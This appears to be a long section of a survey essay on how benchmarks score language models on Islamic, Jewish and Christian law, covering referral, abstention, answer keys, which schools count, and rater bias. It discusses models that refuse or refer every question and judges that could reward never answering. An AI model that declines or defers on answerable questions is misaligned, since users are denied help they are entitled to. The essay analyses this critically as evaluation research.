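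The judge has the hardest task because an answer can amount to a ruling without being worded as one. J. Weekly describes a model's reply to someone whose only exit apparently involved an electrical device, which observant Jews avoid operating on the Sabbath. The model listed four ways to make using the device permissible. Three were legal workarounds, such as pressing a button with a knuckle instead of a finger, and the fourth was to consult a local Orthodox rabbi. A judge that looked only for a referral would pass this reply, although a user in a hurry would probably stop reading at the knuckle workaround and miss the referral.

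### Deferring to the user's own rabbi

In FaithfulBench, Kadous and colleagues use referral more selectively. When a Jewish scenario involves a genuine dispute, the marking guide defers to the person's own rabbi. The Eastern Christian guides name the dispute when the churches disagree, and the Protestant guide refers disputed questions to the user's own church. If the sources agree, though, the model has to say what they require, and a bare "ask your priest" about euthanasia scores 0 at best.

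This rule is better than requiring a referral every time because it distinguishes a careful model from an evasive one. But the paper doesn't report how many of the 48 Jewish scenarios involve a genuine dispute, or how models score on them.

FaithfulBench and Sefaria also differ on whether an answer should leave the decision to the user. When Kadous and colleagues read replies with negative scores, they found that models often restated binding rules as options and told users that only they could know what was best. They trace this to secular counselling, which puts the client's own choice first. Sefaria's judge passes an answer that leaves the decision to the user. A reply that ended "these are the sources, and the choice is yours" could pass Sefaria's test and lose marks in FaithfulBench. The two differ partly because Sefaria runs a library, while the FaithfulBench user has asked for advice.

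### Saying "I don't know"

A model can also decline to answer without referring the user to anyone. Atif and colleagues note that Islamic scholars have long valued this, and quote a proverb popular among jurists that whoever says "I don't know" has gathered half of knowledge. They tested whether models would decline on 12 of the FiqhQA questions, each asked for all four schools in both languages, for a total of 48 prompts per language.

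They tried two sets of instructions on the three best models. The basic version told the model to say "I don't know" at the slightest suspicion that it might not know the answer, "or you will go to jail". The strict version added that the user would also be imprisoned and fined for a mistake, and asked for answers only when the model was extremely confident. Some of the results, in percent (the figures marked with an asterisk are what the other two leave over):

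| Instructions and language | Model | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, Arabic | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90 | 9 | 1 |
| Basic, English | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20 | 45 | 40 |
| Basic, English | GPT-4o | 0 | 56 | 45 |
| Basic, English | Fanar | 25 | 27* | 48 |
| Strict, Arabic | GPT-4o | 38 | 32* | 30 |
| Strict, English | Fanar | 4 | 42 | 54 |

The published figures are approximate. Each of the 48 prompts counts for about 2%, and Gemini's English figures add up to 105%. Still, some differences are far too large to be rounding errors. Gemini declined nine times in ten in Arabic but only twice in ten in English, on the same questions. Fanar declined 84% of the Arabic prompts under the strict instructions, but in English the stricter wording made it decline less often. Whether these models declined seems to have depended more on the language and phrasing of the prompt than on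 their knowledge.

Gemini must also have declined many Arabic questions that it could have answered at least partly, since it was completely wrong on only 23% of them in the main test, which did not include these warnings. All three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at predicting which questions they will get wrong. Without such warnings, models may hardly decline at all. Elmahjub and colleagues, who adopted abstention as a measure after FiqhQA, describe models that answered fewer than half of the questions correctly and declined fewer than 1%.

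Atif and colleagues count a reply as an abstention only if the model answers "I don't know". A reply such as "this depends on your circumstances, so ask a mufti" would get no credit as an abstention. The test therefore measures whether a model admits ignorance, not whether it recognises that a question needs a person. If a woman is menstruating during the pilgrimage and has a flight to catch, a model may do well to refer her to somebody who can ask about her situation, even if it can state all four schools' rulings.

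### Models that always refer

The obvious weakness of rewarding referral is that a model can refer everybody. It would never issue a ruling or misreport a school, and it would be no use to anyone. Whether it would also get a high score depends on the price of a mistake. Suppose that a right answer earns one point, declining earns nothing and a wrong answer costs c points. On the Arabic figures, the average scores per question would be:

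- GPT-4o, strict instructions: 0.32 − 0.30c
- Gemini, basic instructions: 0.09 − 0.01c
- A model that always declines: 0

If the penalty for a wrong answer, c, is even slightly larger than the reward for a right one (above 1.07), the model that always declines beats GPT-4o. It beats Gemini as well only when c is above nine points. Dar Al-Ifta would presumably set c high, since it regards a mufti as speaking on God's behalf, but a very high c would give the best score to a model that never answers.

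Many questions don't need a referral. Mann asked three AI models which blessings to say over seven foods. All three were right about the foods with one correct answer, but they differed on the foods whose blessings authorities dispute. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates his distinction between settled and disputed questions. Someone who asks which blessing to say over an apple needs the blessing, and a judge that treats every direct answer as a ruling would mark that helpful reply wrong. Sefaria doesn't say how its judge treats such questions.

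### Choosing sources is also a choice

A reply that gives no ruling can still lead the user to one. Suppose a model answers the funeral question by accurately quoting the report that Muhammad prayed for the Najashi, and otherwise only tells the user to ask an imam. Most readers would conclude that the prayer is allowed, because the report doesn't include the Hanafi and Maliki argument that it was a privilege of the Prophet. Similarly, a reply about rice at Passover could favor one ruling by quoting Karo at length and mentioning Isserles only in the last line.

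Adding more explanation would help, but explaining a text means interpreting it. Ata, in *Can Muslims use AI to interpret holy Quran?*, reports that Egypt's Grand Mufti also considers it impermissible to rely solely on AI for the meaning of the Qur'an. Sefaria designed its assistant not to produce its own interpretations, and to reflect a diversity of perspectives "when relevant". A person or model must then decide when other perspectives are relevant. Evaluators could check for bias by showing the replies to people who don't know the law and asking them what they think it is. If nearly all of them inferred the same ruling on a disputed question, the reply would not be neutral.

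A test should penalise a chatbot for posing as a denomination's rabbi, but not for reporting what a denomination has decided. Sefaria refuses to adopt a denominational voice, citing its non-denominational status. There is a good case for this policy, because users could easily mistake the answer of a chatbot playing an Orthodox rabbi for a real rabbi's decision. But a Conservative Jew may reasonably want to know what her movement's law committee has decided, and a chatbot can report that without speaking in the committee's name.

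The policy also fits some movements better than others. Leaving the decision to the user suits Reform Judaism, which does not regard halakha as binding, better than it suits an Orthodox user who would expect to follow a posek. Kadous and colleagues make a broader point, describing models' habits of counselling as a particular tradition presented as neutral. Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), likewise holds that technology is "never neutral" because it takes on the characteristics of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it. None of this makes Sefaria's policy wrong, but it is a position on religious authority that some of the assistant's users will not share.

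### Combining the scores

A fairer test would use three criteria together, because each is easy to satisfy alone. The table applies them to replies about the funeral prayer, on which the four schools are split between two positions.

| Reply | Sources accurate | Positions covered | Refers the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ask your imam." | none cited | 0 of 2 | yes |
| Quotes the report about the Najashi, then refers | yes | 0 of 2 | yes |
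| "It is not prescribed", citing a Hanafi manual | yes | 1 of 2 | no |
| Gives both rulings with each side's argument, then refers | yes | 2 of 2 | yes |

Source accuracy (A) can be the share of a model's claims about texts and schools that are true. This includes claims about which school holds which ruling, as in attributed scoring. Coverage (C) can be the share of recognised positions that the model presents on disputed questions. For referral, reviewers would first mark which questions need a qualified person. If T is the share of those questions on which the model refers the user, and D is the share of the remaining questions on which it answers directly, the referral score is:

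J = T + D − 1

A model that always refers gets 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and so does one that never refers. Multiplying the three scores prevents a model from making up for a failure on one with success on another. For a model with A = 0.95, C = 0.80, T = 0.90 and D = 0.70, the result would be:

0.95 × 0.80 × (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.46

Multiplying the three scores is harsh because a model that set out every dispute perfectly but sent people to an imam to ask when dawn prayer begins would score zero, even though many of them would find it useful. A builder should therefore publish the three scores beside their product.

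Even so, the combined score would miss several things. Coverage is the same whether a position gets a paragraph or half a sentence. The referral score doesn't reflect whether the user has a rabbi or mufti to ask, or can reach one in time. The formula also doesn't measure whether the user can follow the sources, and most users of a public chatbot are not scholars who would check them. Mann considers AI useful to scholars who check everything, but thinks it is usually "highly irresponsible" for other people to get Torah information from it.

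The approach also still requires most of the work of building a tagged answer key. Checking links requires no knowledge of the law, but measuring coverage requires a list of the recognised positions on each disputed question. Reviewers also have to agree on which questions are disputed and which of them need a scholar. Triple divorce, for example, looks settled to a reviewer who counts only the four Sunni schools, but disputed to one who also counts Ibn Taymiyya.

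## Which schools and authorities count

Every way of building an answer key requires deciding which authorities count. A builder who writes one gold answer has to choose whose answer to use. Keeping only the questions on which authorities agree means deciding whose agreement matters, and naming the school in the question or tagging each answer by school requires a list of schools.

Benchmark designers who score only a reply's sources must still decide which authorities count. Abdelaal and colleagues took their hadith questions from the six collections that Sunni Muslims consider most reliable. Elmahjub and colleagues count *al-Kafi*, a Twelver Shi'i hadith collection, among their authoritative works. A judge using the first list could reject a citation of *al-Kafi* that a judge using the second would accept.

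Even if a builder chooses the list of schools and authorities for practical reasons, such as which books are available, the choice amounts to a religious judgement about whose law counts. The builder also has to decide which opinion represents each school, and whether a user may choose freely among the schools' answers.

### Lists of Islamic schools

The main benchmarks disagree about which schools to include. The last row of the table is a declaration by Muslim scholars, not a benchmark.

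| List | Four Sunni schools | Twelver | Zaydi | Zahiri | Ibadi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiqhQA | yes | no | no | no | no |
| IslamicMMLU, jurisprudence | yes | no | no | no | no |
| IslamicLegalBench | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Amman Message | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The Ibadi school, which is neither Sunni nor Shi'i, is strongest in Oman. The religion questions in *FarsEval-PKBETS* (2025), a benchmark for Persian-language models, are mainly about Shi'i Islam, and some test whether a model is biased towards other sects and religions.

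Adding a school introduces a new ruling for some questions but not for others. On the absent funeral prayer, Twelver jurists require the body to be present, while the Zahiri jurist Ibn Hazm accepts the prayer. The gold answer already includes both positions, so adding these schools gives it more tags but no new ruling.

A question about whether zakat is due on savings has one answer if the benchmark's list contains only Sunni schools, and two if it includes the Twelvers. Sunni muftis today generally require zakat of 2.5% on savings. Most Twelver jurists limit zakat to nine kinds of property, which include gold and silver coins but not banknotes, and separately require a fifth of a year's surplus income (*khums*).

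This matters for SAHM, where zakat is the largest subject. Elbadry and colleagues want to accept any "legitimate" ruling on disputed questions, which requires deciding whose rulings are legitimate. They note that Shi'i schools may also differ on finance, but most of the fatwa websites they use are Saudi, so the alternatives in their reference answers are probably Sunni.

Adding schools to the list can also make a test weaker. The four Sunni schools forbid temporary marriage, in which the couple agree on an end date in advance, but Twelver law permits it. If the list includes Twelver law, any-valid scoring would accept either answer. Attributed scoring would still mark a model wrong for telling a Hanafi user that his school permits temporary marriage.

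### The Amman Message

A benchmark builder could borrow a list of schools instead of drawing one up. King Abdullah II of Jordan sent three questions to 24 senior scholars: who is a Muslim, whether one Muslim may declare another an apostate, and who may issue fatwas. He then convened about 200 scholars from 50 countries in July 2005. Their statement, The Amman Message (2005), names the eight schools in the table and cites supporting fatwas from the head of al-Azhar and Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, a leading Twelver jurist. Few other lists have such broad support, and the International Islamic Fiqh Academy reaffirmed this one a year later in *Declaration 152* (2006).

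However, the scholars were mainly settling who is a Muslim. They declared that followers of the eight schools are Muslims and that nobody may call them apostates. A Hanafi jurist can accept this and still consider a temporary marriage void. The summary in the Royal Islamic Strategic Studies Centre's *Amman Message* goes further, stating that the scholars recognised the "validity" of all eight schools. The original wording partly supports this, since it requires anyone who issues fatwas to follow the schools' methods. The list is a good reason to include all eight schools in a benchmark that calls itself Islamic, but a weaker reason to treat their answers as interchangeable.

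The statement is harder to apply to Salafi jurists who decline to follow a school. It forbids calling adherents of "true Salafi thought" apostates, without defining "true". But its rule about the schools' methods would disqualify many Salafi jurists from issuing fatwas, so on this reading they would count as Muslims but not as authorities on law.

Leaving such jurists out would remove some of the most widely read fatwas, but labelling their rulings by school can be inaccurate. Ibn Baz's ruling on zakat for gold jewellery contradicts the Hanbali school, so tagging it "Hanbali" would be wrong. The ruling matches the Hanafi position, but he based it on hadiths rather than Hanafi doctrine, so tagging the answer with his name would be more accurate.

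Declaration 152 encourages this way of reasoning. The academy advises anyone who chooses between rulings by the strength of their proof not to favour their own school or the predominant school in their country. A jurist who follows this advice consistently will produce answers that can't be labelled with any one school.

### Jewish movements and Christian churches

Jewish movements do not recognise one another's authorities equally. Conservative rabbis use the *Shulchan Arukh* and later Orthodox responsa, but Orthodox rabbis do not accept the rulings of the Conservative law committee. In 1973, the committee voted to count women towards the minyan, the ten adults needed for public prayer. JTA's *Minyan Equality Raises Storm* reports an "outpouring of criticism" from Orthodox spokesmen. The Conservative movement, in turn, does not treat Reform responsa as authoritative.

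A builder who lists only the authorities that both Orthodox and Conservative rabbis accept will have a largely Orthodox list. Listing the three movements side by side treats them as equal authorities on halakha, which Orthodox rabbis deny. Some rabbis will disagree with whichever list the builder chooses.

For Christian law, the list has to go well beyond the two Catholic codes. Orthodox churches share a body of ancient canons, but each self-governing church applies them through its own bishops. Anglican provinces each make their own canons, and no body legislates for all of them. Suppose a widower asks whether he may marry his late wife's sister:

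| Law | Answer |
|---|---|
| Latin Catholic code | Yes |
| Eastern Catholic code | Only with a dispensation |
| Orthodox canons | Traditionally no, though a bishop may make an exception |
| Church of England | Yes |

Among a spouse's relatives, the Latin Catholic code bars marriage only with direct ancestors and descendants, such as a wife's mother or daughter. The Eastern Catholic code also bars marriage with her sister. A Ukrainian Catholic who attends a Latin parish generally remains under the Eastern code. A question about marrying a wife's sister therefore has two answers if it specifies only Catholic law.

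### The opinion that represents a school

Every Sunni school contains centuries of internal disagreement, and its jurists developed rules for choosing the opinion that a mufti should normally give. They call an opinion preponderant (*rajih*) if it has the strongest evidence, and well-known (*mashhur*) if it has the widest support. The opinion that muftis actually use is the fatwa-bearing one (*mufta bihi*). These often coincide, but not always. In outline, the rules are:

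| School | How jurists usually choose |
|---|---|
| Hanafi | They start from the best-transmitted works of al-Shaybani and normally prefer Abu Hanifa to his students, unless later jurists adopted the students' view for fatwas. |
| Maliki | They give the well-known opinion, which many define as the one with most supporters, though established court practice could override it. |
| Shafi'i | They prefer al-Shafi'i's later doctrine to his earlier one. Where al-Rafi'i and al-Nawawi agree, they follow them, and where the two differ, they usually follow al-Nawawi. |
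| Hanbali | They rely on later works, especially al-Mardawi's, that sort the conflicting opinions reported from Ahmad ibn Hanbal. |

The same term can mean different things in different schools. In the *Minhaj*, one of the books behind *IslamicTurathBench*, al-Nawawi uses *mashhur* for the better of two opinions of al-Shafi'i when the other is weak. When the other is also strong, he calls the better one *azhar*, "more apparent". A benchmark builder who searched Maliki and Shafi'i books for *mashhur* would collect two different kinds of opinion. Searching the *Minhaj* for *azhar* would be an easy way to find questions on which a second Shafi'i answer deserves some credit.

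The tag "Hanafi" covers such a disagreement about sharecropping, in which a farmer works someone else's land for a share of the crop. Al-Quduri's manual records that Abu Hanifa considered the contract void and that his students Abu Yusuf and al-Shaybani considered it valid. Later Hanafi jurists adopted the students' view for fatwas because people needed the contract. A model that calls sharecropping valid under Hanafi law therefore gives the answer a Hanafi mufti would give, but it would be marked wrong if the benchmark's builder had copied only Abu Hanifa's opinion into the answer key.

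The IslamicLegalBench question that contrasts Abu Hanifa with Abu Yusuf shows one way to avoid this problem. It also requires the model to justify the well-known rule, so answering correctly requires knowledge of both the disagreement and how the school resolved it.

Twelver law needs more specific tags. Most Twelvers follow the rulings of a senior jurist, normally a living one, on matters they can't work out for themselves, and these jurists disagree. Al-Sistani's rulings require the new moon that ends Ramadan to be visible to the naked eye, while Ali Khamenei's allow a sighting through a telescope. Two neighbours who both fit the tag "Twelver" can therefore finish the fast on different days.

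### Karo, Isserles and the Conservative committee

When opinions differed, Karo normally followed the majority among three medieval authorities, Isaac Alfasi, Maimonides and Asher ben Yehiel. Isserles objected that this neglected later Ashkenazi scholars and customs, and added them in his glosses. A benchmark builder can therefore use Karo's text for Sephardi answers, and for Ashkenazi answers use Isserles's gloss if there is one and Karo's text if there isn't.

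This procedure gives a reasonable first draft of the answer key, but the draft still needs revision. Later authorities sometimes rule differently from both men, which is one reason Kadous and colleagues declined to rely on the code without its commentaries. Even for the question of rice at Passover, the label "Ashkenazi" is not specific enough. Most Orthodox Ashkenazi Jews still follow the custom that Isserles recorded, but in 2015 the Conservative law committee permitted Ashkenazi Jews to eat rice.

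Even naming the movement doesn't always produce a single answer. According to the Rabbinical Assembly's *Committee on Jewish Law and Standards*, a responsum becomes an official position of the Conservative movement if at least six committee members vote for it, so contradictory responsa can both be official.

JTA's *What the Conservative Rulings on Homosexuality Really Mean* reports that in 2006 a majority of the 25 members endorsed a paper that opened ordination and commitment ceremonies to gay and lesbian Jews. A majority also endorsed Rabbi Joel Roth's paper, which upheld the ban on both. Each majority required at least 13 votes, so at least one member must have voted for both papers. A third paper, which called for "reparative therapy", received six votes and was also an official position.

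A benchmark question about the Conservative position on ordaining gay rabbis would have had two opposite correct answers that year. The number of correct answers also depended on how many votes a paper needed to pass. The Forward's *Gay Issues Roil Rabbis In Advance Of Parley* describes a fierce argument among Conservative rabbis over a new rule under which the committee could require 20 votes for "momentous" decisions. A paper with a bare majority of 13 would then have failed.

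Individual Conservative rabbis may also depart from the committee's positions, and Orthodox law has a similar principle. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion, an Israeli religious academy, a community may follow its local rabbi even against the majority opinion, and something similar now happens in communities based on identity rather than geography. For some users, the most accurate tag would therefore be a rabbi's name, which no public benchmark could realistically include.

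In FaithfulBench, the tag "Eastern Christian" covers both Orthodox Christians and Eastern Catholics. Kadous and colleagues chose the sayings of the Desert Fathers as its main source because both groups read them, and they left out the discipline of any one church. This works for advice about anger or pride, but it would not work for a divorced person who wants to remarry while their former spouse is alive. An Orthodox bishop may allow a second marriage, but an Eastern Catholic normally needs a finding that the first marriage was never valid. The one-line statement of faith in the prompt doesn't specify which kind of Eastern Christian is asking. Kadous and colleagues' policy of naming such disputes and deferring is sensible for a tag this broad.

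### Choosing the easier ruling

Even if an answer key gives every school's opinion correctly, a user may not be free to choose any of them. Jurists distinguish following another school on a particular matter (*takhayyur*) from combining parts of several schools' rulings in one act (*talfiq*). They argue most about choosing the easiest ruling each time. Ibn Hazm reported a consensus against this, but Ibn al-Humam, a fifteenth-century Hanafi, saw nothing in the law to prevent it.

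The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Exemption and its Ruling* (1993) takes a middle position. A Muslim may follow a more lenient opinion, but not merely because they want to. The main conditions are:

- The opinion is a recognised one that scholars have not called aberrant.
- The person needs it to relieve a hardship.
- The person can judge the matter or relies on someone qualified to do so.
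- The person is not using it to reach an unlawful goal and feels at ease with it.

The academy also forbids *talfiq* in several cases, including when it would overturn a court's judgment, undo an act someone has already carried out under another ruling, or produce a result that no qualified jurist accepts.

These rules give different results for people who rely on equally valid rulings. The Shafi'i woman on pilgrimage who follows the Hanafi school because her flight is leaving appears to meet the conditions if a qualified scholar advises her. The man who takes the Shafi'i ruling on bleeding and the Hanafi ruling on touching his wife does not, because neither school would accept his prayer.

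Whether someone may use a school's ruling can also depend on which ruling they relied on earlier. Suppose a couple marry without the bride's guardian, relying on Hanafi law, and the husband later pronounces divorce three times. He then asks for the Shafi'i ruling on marriage without a guardian, hoping to show that there was never a marriage to dissolve. "Invalid" is the correct Shafi'i answer, and it would pass under any of the scoring rules that use tags. But the academy's rule bars him from using it to undo a marriage he had already treated as valid.

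In these cases, a ruling is valid relative to a school. Whether it is correct for a particular person also depends on why they want it, what they combine it with and what they have already done. A benchmark that scores each question separately can test only validity. Testing these other factors would require a conversation in which the user asks a second question that conflicts with the first.

Some jurists recommend avoiding the dispute by doing what satisfies both sides. The man who bled and touched his wife could wash again, and his prayer would be valid in both schools. This is probably the best practical advice he could get, but an answer key that lists only each school's ruling on each event would omit it.

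### "These and these"

The question of whether both sides of a dispute can be right also arises in Jewish law. Its best-known treatment there is in the Talmud at Eruvin 13b, which appears in Sefaria's *Eruvin*, a selection from that tractate. The schools of Hillel and Shammai, two groups of early rabbis, argued for three years over whose view was the law. A heavenly voice then declared that both views were "the words of the living God" but that the law follows the school of Hillel.

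The reason given is that the members of Hillel's school were patient and humble and taught their opponents' opinions before their own, not that they had better arguments. The same page describes Rabbi Meir as without equal in his generation, but his colleagues could not fully understand his reasoning, so the law does not follow him.

Commentators have tried to explain how contradictory rulings can both be God's words. In Sefaria's *Paradoxes of Oral Torah*, the medieval Spanish commentator Ritva passes on the French rabbis' answer that when Moses received the Torah, he was shown 49 reasons to forbid and 49 to permit on every matter, and God left the decision to the sages of each generation. The article *These and Those Are the Words of the Living God, but* describes the saying as a negotiation between two tendencies in rabbinic thought, one holding that there is a single truth and the other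 that there are several. According to the article, the Jerusalem Talmud leans towards a single truth and cites the text only for its ruling.

A benchmark could reflect both halves of the saying by recording whether the tradition respects each opinion and whether people should act on it. Scoring any valid opinion as correct ignores whether people should act on it, and using a single gold answer leaves out other opinions the tradition respects.

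Applying the general rule in favor of Hillel to every case would also cause errors. The Talmud, in Eruvin, illustrates the dispute with a person who has their head and most of their body in a *sukkah*, the booth used during the autumn festival, but their table in the house. The school of Shammai considers this invalid and the school of Hillel considers it valid, but the *Shulchan Arukh* follows Shammai here. A builder who read only the passage in Eruvin would therefore write the wrong gold answer for its example.

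According to an earlier passage in the same tractate (6b–7a), a person may follow either school consistently, with both its leniencies and its stringencies, but anyone who takes the leniencies of both is wicked, and anyone who takes the stringencies of both is a fool. Newman (2013) reports in *Eruvin 2* that the medieval commentator Rashi applies the second warning to cases where one line of reasoning leads to a strict result on one point and a lenient result on another, so someone who is strict on both contradicts himself. On this explanation, caution alone isn't foolish, so the passage is closer than it first looks to the position of the Muslim jurists who recommend satisfying both sides.

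### Ranking the disagreements

Even a builder with a complete list has to decide how serious each disagreement is. For FMG-Bench, Chao uses "theological triage", a scheme that the American Baptist theologian Albert Mohler popularised in 2004. It classifies core beliefs such as the Trinity as primary, matters that divide churches (such as sacraments, church government and ordination) as secondary, and matters such as the details of the end times as tertiary.

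Chao acknowledges that this is a Protestant ordering. It makes sense if disagreement about such matters doesn't affect a person's standing before God. For Catholics and Orthodox Christians, the sacraments and the ordained ministry are part of what the Church is and how God saves people. Chao therefore adjusts the marking for questions set in those traditions. A reply to a Catholic loses marks if it describes apostolic succession, the unbroken line of bishops from the apostles, as a matter of private opinion.

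Chao also points to similar rankings in the other traditions. The Second Vatican Council taught that Catholic doctrines vary in their relation to the foundation of the faith, and Orthodox theologians distinguish dogma from permissible opinion. These parallels show that ranking doctrines isn't uniquely Protestant, but they don't justify this ranking. Chao places defined dogmas in the top category of the Catholic scheme. The Council of Trent defined ordination as a sacrament in 1563, so a Catholic triage would put the sacramental status of ordination in that category.

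The category affects the score even after the adjustment. Chao limits a reply that denies a core doctrine to 49 points out of 100, a failing score, while a reply on a secondary matter that misrepresents a named tradition can still get 74. Telling a Catholic that the sacrament of ordination is optional can score 25 points more than denying the Trinity, although the Catholic Church defines both the sacrament and the Trinity as dogma. Letting the user's tradition set the category as well as the marking criteria would close this gap, but it would affect few scores because only 16 of the 120 scenarios concern a single named tradition.

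The Amman scholars similarly classified all disagreements among the eight schools as concerning the "ancillary branches" of religion, not its principles. The academy adds "some fundamentals" in the English text of Declaration 152. This matters to Twelvers because they consider belief in a line of divinely appointed leaders after Muhammad a principle of the faith.

### Short lists and long lists

The best argument for covering only the four Sunni schools is that their answers are easier to get right. Most Muslims are Sunni, and the four schools recognize one another as legitimate. A benchmark builder can find all four schools' rulings in one reference work, such as al-Jaziri's, and can more easily find a jurist to check them. Each additional school needs its own books and reviewer. Covering a school with a few careless answers may harm it more than leaving it out, because readers will mistake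 the errors for its law.

Long lists of schools also require many more questions. If a model gets about half the answers right, 20 questions per school give a margin of error of about 22 points, and 200 give about seven. At 200 per school, a benchmark needs 800 questions for four schools and 1,600 for eight. Elmahjub and colleagues followed a minimum-coverage principle, which required every school to appear in several areas of law. This ensures that small schools are included, but doesn't by itself provide enough questions to score a model reliably on each one.

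The argument for a long list is that omitting a group also affects the results. Shi'i Muslims make up roughly a tenth of the world's Muslims and a majority in Iran and Iraq. If a benchmark of "Islamic law" omits their schools, it will mark a correct Twelver answer wrong, and developers who train models to do well on it will teach them to avoid such answers. The omission is also hard to notice because the benchmark will never report a low score for Twelver law.

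Including a school isn't enough if its results disappear into an average. Suppose that 90% of the questions concern Sunni law and 10% Twelver law, and that a model gets 90% of the first group right and 30% of the second:

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%

A Twelver user would be badly misled by that 84%. Publishing a separate score for each school would fix this.

Quality is a good enough reason to include only a few schools, as long as the benchmark's name reflects that limit. IslamicMMLU could keep its four schools and call that part of the test "Sunni jurisprudence". A builder who wants to cover all of Islamic law should start from the eight schools of the Amman Message, explain any omissions, and decide separately how to label jurists who follow no school.

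## How annotators' affiliation changes scores

A benchmark that covers all eight schools of the Amman Message still depends on the people who write its answers, approve them and grade models' replies. Many of these people follow one school or belong to one denomination, and their affiliation can change a model's score at each stage.

In the absent funeral prayer example, a writer who knows Hanafi law best may record "not prescribed" in the answer key without naming the school. A Hanafi reviewer will probably approve that answer because it matches what they learned. A Hanafi grader who marks from personal knowledge may then give the Hanafi reply more points than an equally good Shafi'i one.

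Comparing graders' marks can reveal bias in the grading, but not in the answer key if all graders have to follow it. Someone from another school therefore has to read the key itself.

An expert reviewer of FaithfulBench objected that Kadous and colleagues had checked their Protestant questions against evangelical documents. IslamicMMLU had only one reviewer, so we can't tell whether a scholar from another school would have approved the same answers.

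Kadous and colleagues also name their reviewers and describe their backgrounds, so readers can look for gaps. For instance, Benjamin Olsen, who reviewed the Eastern Christian material, is a Byzantine-rite Catholic, but the material is also meant for Orthodox Christians. An Orthodox reviewer might object to something Olsen would approve, though the shared sources make this less likely.

Affiliation is different from expertise. Suppose a reply says that a woman can validly marry without a guardian. A Hanafi jurist and a Hanbali jurist may be equally learned and know the same evidence, but the Hanafi will call the reply right and the Hanbali will call it wrong. More training would not make them agree, since jurists also learn why their own school reads the evidence as it does. An annotator can also have expertise without affiliation. Olsen, for example, is due to review the Buddhist material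 as well, having studied the sources.

Affiliation and expertise are hard to separate because jurists usually know their own school best. A Hanafi grader may notice that a Hanafi answer omits a condition but miss the same omission in a Hanbali answer. That would make the grader harsher on Hanafi answers, so graders don't always favour their own school.

### A model of affiliation bias

A simple model separates the things that contribute to a mark:

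score = answer quality + rater leniency + b × (rater and answer share a framework) + noise

The bracket equals 1 if the rater belongs to the school whose ruling the answer gives, and 0 otherwise. So b is the number of extra points an answer gets from a rater of its own school. If raters are harsher on their own school, b is negative.

The following marks out of ten are invented. One rater from each school grades the same two answers:

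| | Hanafi answer | Hanbali answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hanafi rater | 9 | 6 |
| Hanbali rater | 5 | 8 |

Ignoring noise, b is the average of the two raters' preferences for their own school's answer:

b = [(9 − 6) + (8 − 5)] / 2 = 3

In the model, the two answers are equally good. The Hanafi rater is one point more lenient, with an average mark of 7.5 compared with 6.5.

Now suppose the panel has three Hanafi raters and one Hanbali rater, who all mark as in the table. The averages would be:

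- Hanafi answer: (9 + 9 + 9 + 5) / 4 = 8
- Hanbali answer: (6 + 6 + 6 + 8) / 4 = 6.5

With one rater from each school, both answers would average 7, so the 1.5-point gap comes entirely from the make-up of the panel. For equally good answers, the gap equals b times the difference between the two schools' shares of the panel, here 3 × (0.75 − 0.25). A model that tends to give Hanafi rulings would therefore outscore an equally good model that tends to give Hanbali ones.

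A balanced panel protects only the schools represented on it. Suppose the Maliki school holds a third position on the question, and a Maliki answer is as good as the other two. That answer would get 6 from the Hanafi rater and 5 from the Hanbali rater, an average of 5.5, because neither rater is Maliki.

The calculation also assumes that both raters favour their own school equally. The same four marks would result if the Hanbali rater had no bias, the Hanafi rater favoured Hanafi answers by six points, and the Hanbali answer was really three points better. The Maliki answer could help to distinguish these explanations. If the bias is equal, the Hanafi rater should give it one point more than the Hanbali rater does. If only the Hanafi rater is biased, the Hanafi rater should give it two points less. (This works only if neither rater leans towards the Malikis.)

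Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a more formal model of this kind, called a many-facet Rasch model. They applied it to nine language models that rated social media comments for hatefulness on a ten-item questionnaire:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k − β

P_k is the probability that a rater chooses mark k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the next mark down. The terms on the right are:

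- θ, how hateful the comment is
- δ, how hard it is for a comment to score highly on that item
- α, the rater's general severity
- τ_k, how hard it is to reach mark k
- β, the rater's extra severity towards comments about a particular group

In a religious-law benchmark, θ would be the quality of the answer and β would be a rater's extra severity towards answers from a particular school. A lower β for the rater's own school would correspond to a positive b. Working with odds also keeps scores within the scale, whereas in the simple model a rater could add three points to an answer that already deserves nine out of ten.

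The β terms were statistically significant in 82 of the 126 combinations of language model and target group. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than the rest of the equation predicted. This shows that a judge can have leanings connected with religion that an average score would hide. It does not establish that automatic judges favour one school of law, because the raters were language models and the groups were the targets of the comments.

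Estimating b is easy when every judge marks every reply. Kadous and colleagues did this with their two automatic judges, each of which marked replies from a model made by its own developer. These are the average scores, on a scale from −1 to +1, when the user's faith was not stated:

| | Gemini 3.6 Flash's replies | Claude Sonnet 5's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini judge | +0.119 | +0.477 |
| Claude judge | +0.087 | +0.479 |

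b = [(0.119 − 0.477) + (0.479 − 0.087)] / 2 = 0.017

That is less than 1% of the scale. This b measures favouritism towards a developer, not a religion. The same calculation would work for jurists, but no human raters scored the FaithfulBench replies.

### Agreement within one school

If all the raters in the invented example are Hanafi, each gives the Hanafi answer 9 and the Hanbali answer 6. They agree perfectly, so Krippendorff's alpha is 1. But the three-point gap could mean that the Hanafi answer is three points better and b is 0, that the answers are equally good and b is 3, or that the Hanafi answer is one point worse and b is 4. Hiring thirty more Hanafi raters would not show which is true, because they would all add the same unknown b to the Hanafi answer.

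We could therefore learn about b from the agreement between FiqhQA's English annotators only if the two came from different schools. The kappa of 0.89 that Elbadry and colleagues report for SAHM measures how consistently two people checked multiple-choice items, including whether each item fit its source fatwa. Two annotators could agree on that fit whichever school the mufti followed.

Sachdeva and Boudol found a similar problem with rating scales. The nine language models agreed fairly well on whether comments called for violence (alpha = 0.758), but the steps of the five-point scale were out of order, a sign that the scale was not working.

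### Five denominations played by one model

Chao used simulated reviewers to check the automatic judges in FMG-Bench. GPT-5.4 played five people: a Southern Baptist pastor, a Catholic theologian trained in Rome, an Eastern Orthodox priest, a Presbyterian pastor, and an Assemblies of God minister who works as a hospital chaplain. Each persona scored replies from all 14 models to 30 scenarios in each of the four settings, producing 8,400 reviews of 1,680 items.

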